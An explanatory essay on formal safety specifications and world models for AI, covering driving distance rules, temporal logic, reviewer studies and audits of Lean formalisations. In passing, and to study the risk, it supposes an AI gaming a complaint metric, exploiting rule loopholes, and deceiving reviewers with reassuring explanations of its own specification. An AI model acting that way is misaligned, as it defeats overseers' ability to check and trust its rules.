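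The slides mention two regulatory precedents. Germany lets developers assume that the car ahead brakes at no more than 10 m/s². UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), on automated lane keeping, classes braking above 5 m/s² by the system as an emergency manoeuvre. It also has a simpler distance rule, which sets the gap as the car's speed multiplied by a time from a table. At 60 km/h, the time is 1.6 s and the gap is 26.7 m. RSS gives 33 m or 19 m, depending on which of the two figures for the car's own brakes is used. The UN table is easier to read than the RSS formula, but it doesn't show what braking was assumed.

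The first global UN rules for fully driverless vehicles, adopted in June 2026, leave more to manufacturers. They require a *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence that the vehicle is safe enough (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The draft did not prescribe a single performance metric, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

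Researchers have also tried to get the numbers from data. The forecasting system in *SafeCast* (2025) infers braking and acceleration limits from recorded traffic, so they vary with the road and the weather. This reduces excessive caution, but the limits then depend on ordinary driving, which rarely includes emergency braking. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) explicitly treats the values as assumptions and repeats its calculations for response times of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 s. This approach is probably more useful to a regulator because it shows how much the results depend on the chosen values.

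### Rules about time

The distance formula applies to a single moment, but a specification also has to cover what happens over time. *Temporal logic* is a formal language for such statements. In its most common form, □ means "at every moment from now on" and ♦ means "now or at some later moment". A rule about recovering a safe gap could be

□(unsafe → ♦safe).

This formula means that whenever the gap is unsafe, it will at some point be safe again. It sets no deadline, so a car that tailgates for an hour and then drops back satisfies it, which the engineer who wrote it might not have intended. Writing ♦≤5s instead would require a safe gap within five seconds.

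Dalrymple and colleagues suggest probabilistic computation tree logic, which adds limits on probability. The guarantee for the power grid could be

P≤0.000001[♦≤24h blackout],

which reads: "The probability that a blackout occurs within the next 24 hours is at most one in a million." The risk limit is now part of the specification, where a reader can find it and object to it.

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that such specifications can express requirements that a reward function, the numerical score used to train many AI systems, typically cannot. Some requirements concern several possible histories at once. For example, if two households with the same needs must receive the same treatment whatever their postcode, a violation can be detected only by comparing households. Other logics express duties and permissions. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) restates RSS as an obligation to avoid aggressive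 driving and a permission to drive assertively.

Writing these formulas takes more work than checking them. Rozier's *Specification* calls specification the biggest bottleneck in formal methods. For one study of automated air traffic control, engineers spent over 100 hours preparing the formulas and the system model, and the computer needed less than ten hours to check them. A larger study took over 1,000 hours to prepare, and its 1,620 checks averaged about five minutes each. Language models can now draft formulas quickly, but people still have to determine whether the drafts are right.

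Computers can find some mistakes in a specification before anyone builds the system. Rozier recommends checking whether each formula can be true, whether its negation can be true, and whether all the formulas can be true together. Every system will fail a formula that can't be true, and every system will pass one whose negation can't be true, which makes that formula worthless as a requirement. A related mistake is a condition that never applies. If a programming error means that the label "unsafe" never switches on, □(unsafe → ♦safe) is true however badly the car drives.

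A harder check is whether any controller could satisfy the specification no matter what happens around it. The requirement that the gap never fall below 43 m passes the simpler checks because it holds on an empty road. But no controller can guarantee it in traffic, where another driver may cut in. RSS avoids this problem by specifying how the car must respond to an unsafe gap. A specification can pass all of these checks and still describe the wrong thing.

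### When rules conflict

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed RSS so that its rules for different nearby cars would not conflict. For each nearby car, RSS sets an upper limit on the vehicle's acceleration, and the vehicle stays within the lowest one. If RSS also required the vehicle to speed up when another car approached fast from behind, the vehicle might have to brake and accelerate at the same time.

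Most sets of rules have conflicts of this kind. For example, a driver may have to cross a solid line to avoid hitting a child. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a *rulebook*, or ranked set of rules, an idea they take from Censi and colleagues. Each rule assigns a value to the car's behaviour, such as how far it crossed the line or how fast it hit something. The designers decide which rules take priority, and they may leave some pairs unranked.

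Suppose the car can swerve one metre over the line and miss the child, or stay in its lane and hit the child at 5 m/s. If the collision rule ranks above the lane rule, swerving is better, even if the car has to cross the line by three metres. A weighted sum of the two violations wouldn't ensure this, because enough distance over the line could outweigh the collision. If swerving left breaks the lane rule and swerving right breaks a rule about parked cars that isn't ranked against the lane rule, the rulebook doesn't determine which way to swerve, and a reader can see that the designers left that choice unspecified.

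Under strict priority, a car that must minimise collision risk before considering anything else would never drive, because driving always carries some risk. Designers can avoid this by setting a risk limit in the collision rule and treating all risks below it as equal. Dalrymple and colleagues would also give the car's backup system a smaller core specification for conditions the main system wasn't designed to handle.

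### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues sort specifications into eight levels, according to how much safety each would provide if people managed to produce it.

| Level | What serves as the specification | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | A model trained only to predict text |
| 1 | The intuitions of human judges | Raters choose the safer of two chatbot answers |
| 2 | Ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI | A language model applies the instruction "avoid harmful advice" |
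| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | The RSS distance rule |
| 4 | Logic that relies on neural networks for some concepts | "Never pass within a metre of a pedestrian", where a network decides what a pedestrian is |
| 5 | Formal rules that AI writes in parts and people audit | An AI drafts rules for each substation, and engineers approve them |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | A household robot must never cause harm, with "harm" formally defined |
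| 7 | A complete account of what humans might want in every context | None exists |

Level 3 is routine in some fields. Engineers write formal rules that require a robot to avoid collisions or a drone to stay within a safe region. Dalrymple and colleagues consider other tasks within reach, such as building a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens and a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials.

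The ranking doesn't account for how difficult each level is, and a higher level isn't always easier to trust. The level 4 rule about pedestrians is easy to read, but nobody can tell by inspecting the network which objects it will recognise as pedestrians. If it fails to recognise wheelchair users, a proof that the car satisfies the specification is no evidence that they are safe. An engineer might therefore reasonably prefer a level 3 rule to keep a metre away from every solid object.

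Another option is to learn the specification from human behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even unlimited data usually fits more than one account of what people want. A driver who always keeps 50 m back may be afraid of a crash or of a fine. Both explanations fit the driver's behaviour on a road with speed cameras, but they lead to different behaviour on a road without them. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the AI stays uncertain about what the person wants and learns through interaction, which gives it a reason to accept correction. However, the AI still needs a correct model of how people's actions reflect their wishes.

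### Specifications that can be fully met

Under the 2024 definition by Dalrymple and colleagues, a safety specification returns a number from 0 to 1. They exclude scores without an upper limit so that an AI can satisfy the specification completely, after which it cannot raise its score any further.

Suppose a grid controller earns a point for every unit of energy it delivers. It could always earn more, perhaps by running lines hotter or encouraging waste. If its specification is instead to meet at least 99.99% of demand, it gains nothing from such measures once it reaches that level.

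To remove the pressure to keep raising a score, designers need a threshold that the system can actually reach. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an upper limit on the score only as a minimum condition, and it isn't enough by itself. A score of 1 − 1/(1 + x), where x is the energy delivered, stays below 1 but never reaches it, so delivering more energy always raises the score. A controller that tries to minimize the probability of a blackout has the same problem, since it can nearly always find another precaution. This is a practical reason to write the risk limit into the specification. Even then, the AI may choose any plan that passes, unless only one does.

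### A causal definition of harm

Many people would like to specify simply that an AI must not cause harm. In an appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues define harm using *causal models*, which are sets of variables with equations that determine each variable from its direct causes. To find out what would have happened if a doctor had chosen another treatment, one changes the treatment variable and recalculates everything that depends on it.

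The definition adds a utility between 0 and 1 for each outcome and a *default utility*, the level considered normal in the situation. An event causes harm if the outcome's utility is below the default and an alternative event would have led to a better outcome.

Suppose a treatment yields a utility of 0.5 when another would have yielded 0.8. If the default is 0.7, the treatment caused harm, because 0.5 is below the default and the patient could have had 0.8. If the default is 0.4, the treatment caused no harm, and the doctor only failed to provide a larger benefit. The patient is in the same condition either way. The default works like a standard of care, so whoever sets it determines whether the treatment counts as harmful.

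The definition handles some difficult cases sensibly. If the patient is dying and 0.5 is the best any treatment can achieve, the doctor causes no harm even with a default of 0.7. Cases of inaction are more awkward. If doing nothing counts as an event, an AI harms everyone below the default whom it could have helped and didn't, but if it never counts, a grid controller that fails to open a breaker during a fire causes no harm.

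The appendix also uses a simplified test of causation, in which one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Suppose two controllers each send a command that is enough on its own to black out the city. Removing either command alone would not have prevented the blackout, so by this test neither controller caused it. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the full definition of causation is more complicated.

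Harm to many people is even harder to specify, because the definition gives a single utility to the whole outcome. Suppose a new schedule saves a million customers a little money but cuts off one resident's ventilator. If the designers give this outcome a utility of 0.8 and the default has 0.7, the schedule causes no harm under the definition. They could set the utility below the default whenever someone dies, but the definition doesn't require them to. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition a starting point and say that applying it in a complex world model is "to put it mildly, a challenge".

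### What the rules leave out

An old objection to formal specifications is that people specify what they can measure, and the measure stops tracking what they care about once a system optimises for it. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this point, known as Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. For example, the number of complaints is a fair measure of the trouble power cuts cause, as long as the only way to reduce complaints is to reduce power cuts. But an AI that also runs the customer website could reduce complaints by making the complaint form hard to find. An AI that can devise more strategies therefore needs a more accurate specification.

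"Harm" is a vague word, and defining it more carefully won't make people agree on what counts as harm. For example, people disagree about whether a chatbot harms someone by encouraging them to leave a secure job. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring only that the AI never give advice it believes to be harmful, but checking this would require a reliable way to find out what the AI believes.

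The most serious difficulty is that a plan can satisfy every written rule and still be terrible. An AI in charge of a region's electricity could keep the blackout risk below one in a million by setting prices so high that factories close and demand collapses. If the designers added a rule about prices, the AI might instead persuade the factories to move away. Each new rule blocks a strategy that someone has thought of, but nobody knows how many others a capable planner could find. Rules about influence are especially hard to write because an adviser should be able to persuade people without manipulating them, and nobody has a formal definition that separates the two.

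This objection is much weaker for a system with few ways to act. An AI that only proposes generator settings can't raise prices or talk to factory owners, and engineers have long experience with the effects of such settings. The objection is strongest for general assistants, whose purpose is to influence what people think and do.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest writing rules for the whole system, such as a minimum distance for a car to keep, rather than for each learned component. But the car still has to measure that distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want to show, using only about 100,000 hours of recorded driving, that sensing errors cause at most 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour. Their approach combines sensors that are meant to fail independently, but heavy snow can blind a camera and a laser scanner at the same time.

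They also suggest deliberately over-strict rules, which are sufficient for safety but not necessary. A car that treats every vehicle ahead as stationary is safe behind a driver who brakes unusually hard. An AI with no incentive to affect anything outside its task would have no reason to drive factories away. But over-strict rules make a system less useful. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that overly defensive cars confuse other drivers and block traffic, and an AI forbidden to do anything risky may do nothing. Strict rules work best where refusing causes little disruption. A DNA synthesiser can reject a doubtful order and leave it to a person, but a car on a motorway can't just stop.

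Dalrymple and colleagues add that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the AI should do, or at least of what developers should train it for. This is true, but a missing rule may do more damage when the system comes with a guarantee. People are likely to keep watching a system if they know it has only passed some tests, but they may stop once there is a proof, even though the proof covers only the rules someone wrote down.

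Finally, they expect AI to help by proposing specifications, criticising them, and finding cases where two candidates disagree. The distance rule shows how this could work. French drivers must keep a gap of at least two seconds, according to CEDR, an association of European road authorities. At 20 m/s that is 40 m, close to the 43 m from RSS in the first example. At 10 m/s, the French rule requires 20 m and RSS only 16 m, but at 130 km/h the French rule requires 72 m and RSS 114 m. A program can find these differences instantly, and they are much easier to discuss than the formulas. But comparing the rules won't reveal anything both leave out, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. Someone who understands both rules also still has to decide which is right at each speed.

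## Whether people can read and check formal specifications

To choose between two distance rules, someone has to know what each one allows. Many researchers in formal methods expect logic to help, because a formula has one exact meaning, its symbols stand for things people recognise, and it is far shorter than a neural network. If they are right, people can read a rule written in logic and judge what a system that follows it will do.

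Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, looked for evidence that people can interpret formal specifications in research on temporal logic from 2012 to 2022. They found 25 papers that presented specifications as interpretable. The researchers in these papers had not tested this claim on anyone but themselves.

### Capture the flag

Siu and colleagues at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory then tested the claim on 62 adults, recruited from a pool of volunteers from the general public and from research groups in formal methods. Thirteen counted as familiar with the field. Each participant saw maps of a simple capture-the-flag game and specifications for the blue team's moves. The specifications were written in signal temporal logic (STL), a version of temporal logic for measured quantities and time windows. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red players, who never moved.

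Participants had to say whether blue would win with every plan that satisfied the specification, whether some such plan would lose, or whether no plan could satisfy it. Each person answered 30 questions, drawn at random from 60, and earned 67 cents for each correct answer. Some questions showed the specification as a raw formula, and others showed it in English, with one condition per line, or as a decision tree.

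Participants got 45% right on average. Guessing at random would get 33%, but approving every specification without reading it would get about 50%, because half of them were valid.

Participants usually recognised valid specifications, but they also usually approved ones that let blue lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people stopped checking once they found one winning plan, although a specification is only as safe as the worst plan it allows. A safety reviewer who did the same would approve a specification that allowed one safe plan, even if it also allowed dangerous ones.

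Participants preferred the English version, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main problem. Familiarity with formal methods correlated weakly with score (0.28), and scores varied widely among the experts. The experts were also very confident, and they were no less confident when they were wrong.

In *STL*, a follow-up with almost the same title, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether people do better if they have to work through examples. Their 55 participants played a simpler game, in which blue had to reach a target within 30 steps and stay more than one square away from red. Participants chose between "always wins" and "can lose", so guessing would give 50%. The formulas were longer, with 43 to 97 symbols instead of 17 to 49.

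One group only read the specifications. The other two had to draw paths that satisfied the formula. They needed three winning paths to approve a specification, or one losing path to reject it. For one of these two groups, software checked each path and refused any that broke the formula.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths without a check | 66% | 36 minutes |
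| Drew paths with a software check | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%, and the differences between the groups were not significant. Accuracy had previously been 45%, but people then had three answers to choose from instead of two, so the rise doesn't show that they had become better readers. In the group without the software check, 34% of the paths broke the formula they were supposed to satisfy.

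The drawing task may have failed because three winning paths don't rule out a losing one, and a single losing path is enough to prove a specification bad. Participants who wrongly approved a bad specification were more likely to have drawn paths that satisfied it, so they had understood the formula well enough to find three ways to win. One participant had a better method. They imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and looked for a way it could get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants, whose jobs train them to look for loopholes.

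### Trained reviewers with tools

Neither experiment measured how well a trained reviewer does with good software. Most participants were novices, they had a single session, and only a few dollars depended on their answers. They also checked the specification by hand. The conditions for winning are easy to formalise, so a program could have compared them with the specification and printed a losing path.

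The game was easier than real validation in one respect, because outside a game that program would often have nothing to compare the specification with. Hurley and colleagues give the example of someone who wants a robot to "watch out for nearby cyclists". Nobody has a formal definition of this, so a person has to judge whether the specification captures it.

Studies of trained readers give better but still mixed results. Siu and colleagues describe a university course on specification in which students correctly interpreted the symbols of Z, a specification language, 89% of the time, logical implications 79% of the time, and incomplete operations 63% of the time. In another study, computer scientists trained in Z reverted to everyday reasoning when a formula mentioned familiar things. Students and researchers who knew temporal logic did better when they only had to say whether one sequence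 of events satisfied a formula. That is much easier than judging whether every sequence the formula allows is acceptable.

A good interface also helps. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people with no training in logic used a structured interface to read and write temporal-logic queries about an AI agent's behaviour. On every question, their success rate was significantly above the researchers' threshold. This suggests that ordinary users can work with the notation, though writing a short query is easier than approving a safety specification.

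Adding reviewers improves accuracy only modestly. If three people are each right 65% of the time and make independent errors, their majority vote is right 72% of the time. The gain is smaller if they all look for a winning plan and stop there, because their errors are then not independent.

### Errors that expert review missed

Much of the recent evidence comes from work in Lean, a language for writing mathematical statements, programs and proofs, which has its own proof checker. AI systems now translate large numbers of textbooks, research papers and programming problems into Lean. The proof checker can't verify that a translation has the same meaning as the original, so researchers have asked experts to compare them.

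In *AuXSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had AI models write Lean specifications and programs for 3,037 programming problems. One of the researchers then checked 300 of them against the original descriptions, without help from AI, and found errors in 21. A later attempt at a proof exposed an error in one more, bringing the total to 22 (7%).

Each specification had two versions, one for people to read and one for the computer to run. Wang and colleagues also had proofs that the two versions agreed. In nine of the 14 specification errors they found, both versions were wrong in the same way, so the computer had already proved that they agreed. The reviewer missed two other errors, which were found only when a proof failed.

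One of those two mistakes was in how the formula was grouped, and the formula looked correct to a reader. A similar mistake could happen in a power grid rule meant to say: "For every line in the region, the breaker is open if and only if the line has failed." Lean would group the parts differently: "For every line, the statement 'if it is in the region, its breaker is open' is true if and only if the line has failed." The inner statement is automatically true for a line outside the region, so the rule would require every such line to have failed.

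Wang and colleagues also had two experts review 100 specifications that their own trained models had written and that had passed all the automatic checks. Ten were wrong, and all ten lacked a condition on the permitted inputs. Omissions like these are easy to miss because everything written down is correct.

Specifications written by people have similar problems. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues spent ten months writing 50 recent theorems in Lean by hand and reviewed each one in depth. They then asked AI models to audit the results, and the models found mistakes in 11 of them and missing assumptions in seven of the published papers. They also mention a public collection of 3,604 formal statements whose maintainers have accepted 511 corrections so far. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an audit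 of CLEVER, a set of 161 problems for testing AI on verified programming. AI agents flagged 80 of its reference entries, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding.

A complete proof doesn't reveal whether a formal statement matches the original. In *Paper2Lean* (2026), an AI system translated 20 mathematics papers into Lean and proved every statement. Two experts then examined each paper and found that 21 statements, in seven papers, didn't match the original.

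Corrections also tend to go in one direction. *Fyan* (2026) reports a recheck of 300 formal statements already labeled as consistent or inconsistent with their source. The recheck changed 56 labels from "consistent" to "inconsistent" and none the other way. It used a stricter criterion, which explains part of this, but the direction is the same as in the capture-the-flag experiment.

The newest AI models make far fewer translation errors. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, built an agent on GPT-5.2 that produced valid Lean for 198 of 227 textbook statements. A majority of three blind reviewers found that at least 54 of the 198 had the wrong meaning. The researchers then tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on the same statements. Automatic judges rejected 54 of their translations, but a closer review found real errors in only four of those. The study's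 human reviewers agreed with one another on only 76–91% of cases, so for the best models, disagreement between reviewers may now be a bigger problem than translation errors. However, safety rules often lack the fairly exact meaning of a textbook theorem.

Two studies asked people for their opinions of AI-written software specifications. In *From Law to Gherkin* (2025), ten people made 120 assessments of specifications that a language model derived from food-safety law, and 64 of their 105 comments raised possible problems. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 students gave good ratings to AI-written specifications for 14 functions. Neither study measured how many errors the readers missed, which matters more for safety than their opinions.

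### Asking about cases where two rules disagree

People are better at judging one case than a whole formula, and several tools take advantage of this. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) defines its title term as turning what a user informally wants into specifications that a computer can check, ranging from a few tests to full specifications in logic. In Lahiri's example, a user asks to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user might want 1, 2, 3, 4, which keeps one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, which drops every repeated number. The user can choose between these results without reading code or logic.

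TiCoder, a tool that Lahiri and his colleagues developed, finds such cases automatically:

1. The user describes a program in ordinary language.
2. A language model writes several candidate programs and some tests.
3. TiCoder looks for inputs on which the candidates give different results.
4. It shows the user one such input with a proposed result, and the user answers "yes", "no" or "undefined".
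5. It discards the candidates that conflict with the answer and repeats the process.

In one study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% without it. The study was small and used short benchmark problems, but the improvement was much larger than Hurley and colleagues got from asking people to draw their own examples. TiCoder chooses the informative cases for the user, whereas participants in the game had to find them.

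*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes a program that finds the temporal logic formula a person intends by asking them about example sequences. Suppose a delivery robot's owner wants every pickup to be followed by a delivery before the next pickup. One candidate formula captures this, and another only requires a delivery at some point after each pickup. The program finds a sequence that one formula allows and the other forbids, such as pickup, pickup, delivery, and asks the owner whether it is acceptable. The owner says no, and the program discards the second formula along with every other candidate that allows the sequence. It found the intended rule after 16 questions.

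The program starts with every formula up to a certain size, sometimes millions of candidates. In tests on 36 rules, it always found the right one if it compared all the remaining candidates, and it needed on average fewer than seven questions after an initial ten. But these tests used a simulated teacher that answered every question correctly. One wrong answer from a person would permanently eliminate the intended rule. Someone who answers 95% of questions correctly has only a 44% chance of getting 16 in a row right, so a practical version would have to ask some questions more than once.

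### Translating formulas back into English

Another way to check a formal statement is to translate it back and compare the result with the original. *EconCSLib* (2026), a project that puts economics research into Lean, shows reviewers the statement from the paper, the Lean version, and an AI's translation of the Lean version into ordinary mathematics. The AI hasn't seen the paper. If it had, it might fill in a condition that the Lean version lacks, and the reviewer wouldn't notice the gap.

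The project hasn't measured how many errors back-translation catches, and mistakes in the formal statements remain its most common problem. For example, a Lean statement may assume something the paper proves. Back-translation should be good at exposing a missing or altered condition, because the reviewer can compare two similar texts. It is less useful when the translation is accurate but the rule has consequences nobody thought of. Participants in the first Lincoln Laboratory experiment did no better with English than with formulas. Hurley and colleagues left English out of their experiment because earlier research had found that it encourages readers to rely on everyday intuition instead of logic.

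### Edge cases and deliberate mistakes

Software can also look for behaviour that satisfies a rule only barely. In signal temporal logic, a program can calculate how close a path comes to breaking the formula. Hurley and colleagues suggest generating a varied set of near misses and showing them to the reviewer, though they haven't tested this. For a power grid, one near miss might be a schedule that cuts off the same village every evening without meeting the official definition of a blackout. Most people would spot the problem with that schedule more easily than the flaw in the definition.

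AI systems can also search for contradictions in the rules. While developing *Vero* (2026), a test of whether AI can build verified software, the researchers had AI agents try to prove that a specification was impossible to satisfy, conflicted with another, or would be broken by a program known to be good. Any such proof is strong evidence of a mistake. The agents found two contradictory rules for one text-decoding function and seven rules in another project that lacked a necessary condition.

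A tester can check whether a specification is too weak by deliberately making a correct result wrong and seeing whether the specification rejects it. Lahiri describes a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists share. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats, and expert reviewers had rated it "strong". But an empty result satisfies it, whatever the lists contain. It should have required an element to be in the result *if and only if* it is in both lists.

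The same idea can test the reviewers. *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) tested AI auditors on a sound version and a defective version of each of 12 programming tasks. All 24 versions had passed formal verification. The auditors caught 10 of the 12 defects at first and all 12 after retries, and they accepted every sound version. This is a good result, but the sample is small. An auditor who misses 22% of defects would still catch all 12 about once in 20 attempts. An organisation could test its human reviewers by mixing specifications with known defects into their normal work and counting how many of these they approve.

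### The Salt method

Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, combines several of these ideas in what he calls the Salt method. Over five weeks in July and August 2026, he directed a group of AI agents that produced a large body of formal mathematics, a verified compiler and the design of a small processor. He read none of the proofs. For each request, the agents had to return five things:

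- the program or design itself
- a formal specification of what it should do
- a proof, accepted by the proof checker, that the program or design satisfies this specification
- tests, some of them designed to fail if the proof is empty
- a restatement of the specification in simpler terms, with a machine-checked proof that it follows from the original

Unlike an ordinary summary, the restatement in the last item can't claim more than the specification does. Suppose a specification guarantees that there will be no blackout if the weather is mild. An AI could leave the weather out of an English summary, but it couldn't prove the restatement "there will be no blackout", because that doesn't follow from the specification. The system therefore guarantees everything in the restatement, as long as the reader understands the words as the specification defines them. The restatement can still mislead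 if "blackout" has a strange definition. It can also leave out parts of the specification, so readers have to notice if something they care about is missing.

Before any code is written, the person writes down the goal in ordinary language. The AI looks for contradictions and gaps, lists which cases the goal covers and which it leaves out, and suggests changes with their advantages and drawbacks. It then interviews the person and records the answers. The result is a set of requirements in ordinary language, with criteria for success that nobody can change later to fit what the agents built. After the work is done, the person can ask the agents further questions, such as why an assumption is necessary or what would happen without it.

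Hickey reports that during two weeks of the mathematics work, the proof checker and the agents caught enough design errors to bring the numbering in the log to 256. No incorrect proof got into the record. These figures don't show how many misunderstood specifications remained. Hickey, a specialist in formal methods, was the only reader, and he doesn't claim that the method would work for others. He also spent nearly eight hours a day on the work during the five days for which he measured his time.

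The Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, the British funding agency, includes research on human–computer interfaces that would let experts in fields such as energy or medicine write, question and audit specifications without being logicians. Lahiri calls the design of such interaction largely unexplored. The Lincoln Laboratory results suggest that users' opinions are a poor guide to how well these tools work, since participants preferred the English format even though it didn't make them more accurate. A better measure is how often users reject bad specifications.

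### When an AI explains its own rule

A grid operator who can't read a specification might ask the AI that wrote it to explain it. If that AI must also obey the specification, the operator's check is circular. An AI that does better under a loose rule could describe the rule in reassuring terms, show the operator only harmless cases, or hide a loophole in a definition that few people would look up.

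Weak specifications are already common when an AI writes its own. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), a test in which AI agents fix software and prove the fix correct, auditors rejected between a third and a half of the specifications that agents wrote in one setting, and close to two thirds when the agents had to do the whole task themselves. *SWE-Proof* argues against letting an agent review its own specification because the agent has already settled on an interpretation of the request. This reason applies even if the agent isn't trying to cheat, and the rejections don't mean that these agents were.

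*SWE-Proof* therefore uses separate auditors. One tries to write a faulty program that satisfies the specification. Another looks for a situation where the specification and the original request conflict. If either succeeds, it produces a concrete example that others can check. If the auditors find nothing, the operator still has to trust that they searched properly.

Concrete cases and proved restatements reduce the need for trust, because an operator can run a disputed case through both rules and a proof checker can confirm that a restatement follows from the specification. But an untrustworthy AI could still choose which cases and restatements the operator sees. Roy and Huang avoid this problem with an ordinary search algorithm that goes through every formula up to a certain size. This works for small formulas, but a power grid has too many possible specifications to list.

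Using a second AI model to review the translations is easier, but the two models may make the same mistakes. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, Gemini-2.5-Pro accepted almost 99% of the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, and the researchers warn that this is not independent confirmation. Their review of the newest models has a similar weakness, because Claude Opus 5.5 helped review its own translations. *M2F* (2026), another project that translates mathematics into Lean, used AI reviewers only to sort the statements and relied on a human expert for the final decision.

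Relying on people alone would also be a mistake, because AI auditors found errors in 11 of the 50 statements that Browning and colleagues had carefully written and reviewed. The best approach is probably to combine methods that miss different errors. Of the 14 specification errors that Wang and colleagues found, human review alone caught nine, proof attempts alone caught two, and both caught the other three.

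All of these error rates come from honest mistakes or from defects that researchers planted. An AI trying to get loopholes past its reviewers would look for the kind they tend to miss, so they could catch a much smaller share. Researchers could measure this by instructing an AI to write specifications with hidden loopholes and misleading explanations, and counting how many the reviewers approve.

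## Modelling the world the system acts in

A DNA synthesiser that refuses every sequence on a fixed list obeys a rule about its outputs. An engineer can verify that rule by comparing what the machine makes with the list. To verify a rule that the machine must never make anything harmful to people, the engineer also has to know what each molecule does inside a body. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore hold that a rule about outcomes needs a world model.

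The model doesn't have to be complete. A power grid model can leave out the colour of the pylons and the position of individual electrons. Coarser models make rules easier to state and verify, but they predict less accurately. A model can also include things that no sensor measures, such as how a group of wise people would judge a result, but this requires modelling those people.

### Six levels of world model

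Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models on the same basis as specifications, by how much safety each would provide.

| Level | World model | On the power grid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the training data and the AI's design contain hidden assumptions | A controller imitates past switching decisions |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network predicts the next hour's power flows |
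| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against models of their own | Engineers check that the generator gives enough weight to their textbook model |
| 3 | Causal models with probabilities, fully audited by experts | Engineers have read and approved every equation |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physical law | A proof shows that the model never understates how hot a line can get |
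| 5 | None; the rule holds in every possible world | The controller never orders a generator above its rating |

Neither Level 0 nor Level 5 uses a model. At Level 0, nobody has examined the assumptions, while at Level 5 the proof doesn't need any. Few rules about outcomes can reach Level 5, because no controller can prevent a blackout in a world where every line fails at once.

A Level 1 simulator may predict an ordinary day better than equations that engineers have audited. But on a day unlike any in their training data, learned models often make wrong predictions with high confidence, and nobody can look up which assumption failed. At Level 3, an expert can find the equation that treats two line failures as independent and object to it.

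Level 4 depends on *sound abstraction*, meaning that the simplified model allows everything that could really happen. Let x be the exact state of a power line and f(x) its state a minute later. Let a map each exact state to a coarse one, and let g give the set of coarse states that the model allows a minute later. In the simplest case, the model is sound if a(f(x)) belongs to g(a(x)) for every x.

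Suppose the coarse states are ten-degree bands, and a line can warm or cool by at most 5°C in a minute. A model in which a line in the 60s stays there for the next minute is unsound, because a line at 68°C could reach 73°C. A sound model has to allow the 50s, 60s and 70s, but its bounds become looser with every step. After three minutes it allows anything up to 100°C, although a line that started below 70°C can't have passed 85°C.

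A system can use different levels of world model for different parts of its environment. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest Level 5 for sensors and a weaker level for the system's interactions with people. A guarantee about blackouts that relies on both models is only as trustworthy as the weaker one.

### Building a model

Engineers have written world models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, and scientists have done the same for epidemics and particle collisions. The people who write a model this way know best what it assumes and where it stops applying. Dalrymple and colleagues place hand-built models at Level 4 or 5, which seems too high. Nobody has derived an epidemic simulator from physics, for example, so Level 3 would fit it better. Dalrymple and colleagues also doubt that people can write an accurate enough model by hand for an economy, an ecosystem or the AI's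 own users.

A language model could instead write a *probabilistic program*, code that makes random choices and so defines a distribution over outcomes. For a power line, the program might draw a wind speed for each hour, look up the line's age, and make the line fail with a probability that depends on both. Engineers can read this code and change the failure rate if they disagree with it. Depending on how thoroughly they audit it, the program could reach Level 2, 3 or possibly 4. Dalrymple and colleagues expect predictive accuracy to be one of the main difficulties.

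Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* cites WorldCoder, an AI agent that builds world models by writing code, as evidence that AI is becoming able to do this work. She doesn't want to automate modelling completely, because an AI could put errors in the model, accidentally or deliberately. She proposes that human experts write the model while narrow AI assistants suggest components and point out surprising consequences.

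A third method learns from data but assigns probabilities to several theories instead of choosing the best one. Exact calculation is usually infeasible, so researchers approximate it with neural networks or random sampling, and the approximation improves with more computing. Suppose that, based on the maintenance logs, there is a 90% probability that wind causes line failures and a 10% probability that ageing joints do. A proposed schedule has a blackout risk of one in a million under the wind theory and 1% under the joint theory. The overall risk is 0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about one in a thousand. If the engineers had used only the likelier theory, they would have calculated one in a million. Yoshua Bengio has proposed a safety check based on this method, but it can't account for a cause that is missing from all the theories.

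A model can also work well without being sound. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in simulation. The hardest part to model was the contact between the paddle's soft rubber and the ball, which the engineers approximated with three extra springs. According to Ammann, the approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most humans, but there is no certified limit on how far the springs depart from real rubber. A similar error in a grid controller could overload a line rather than just lose a point.

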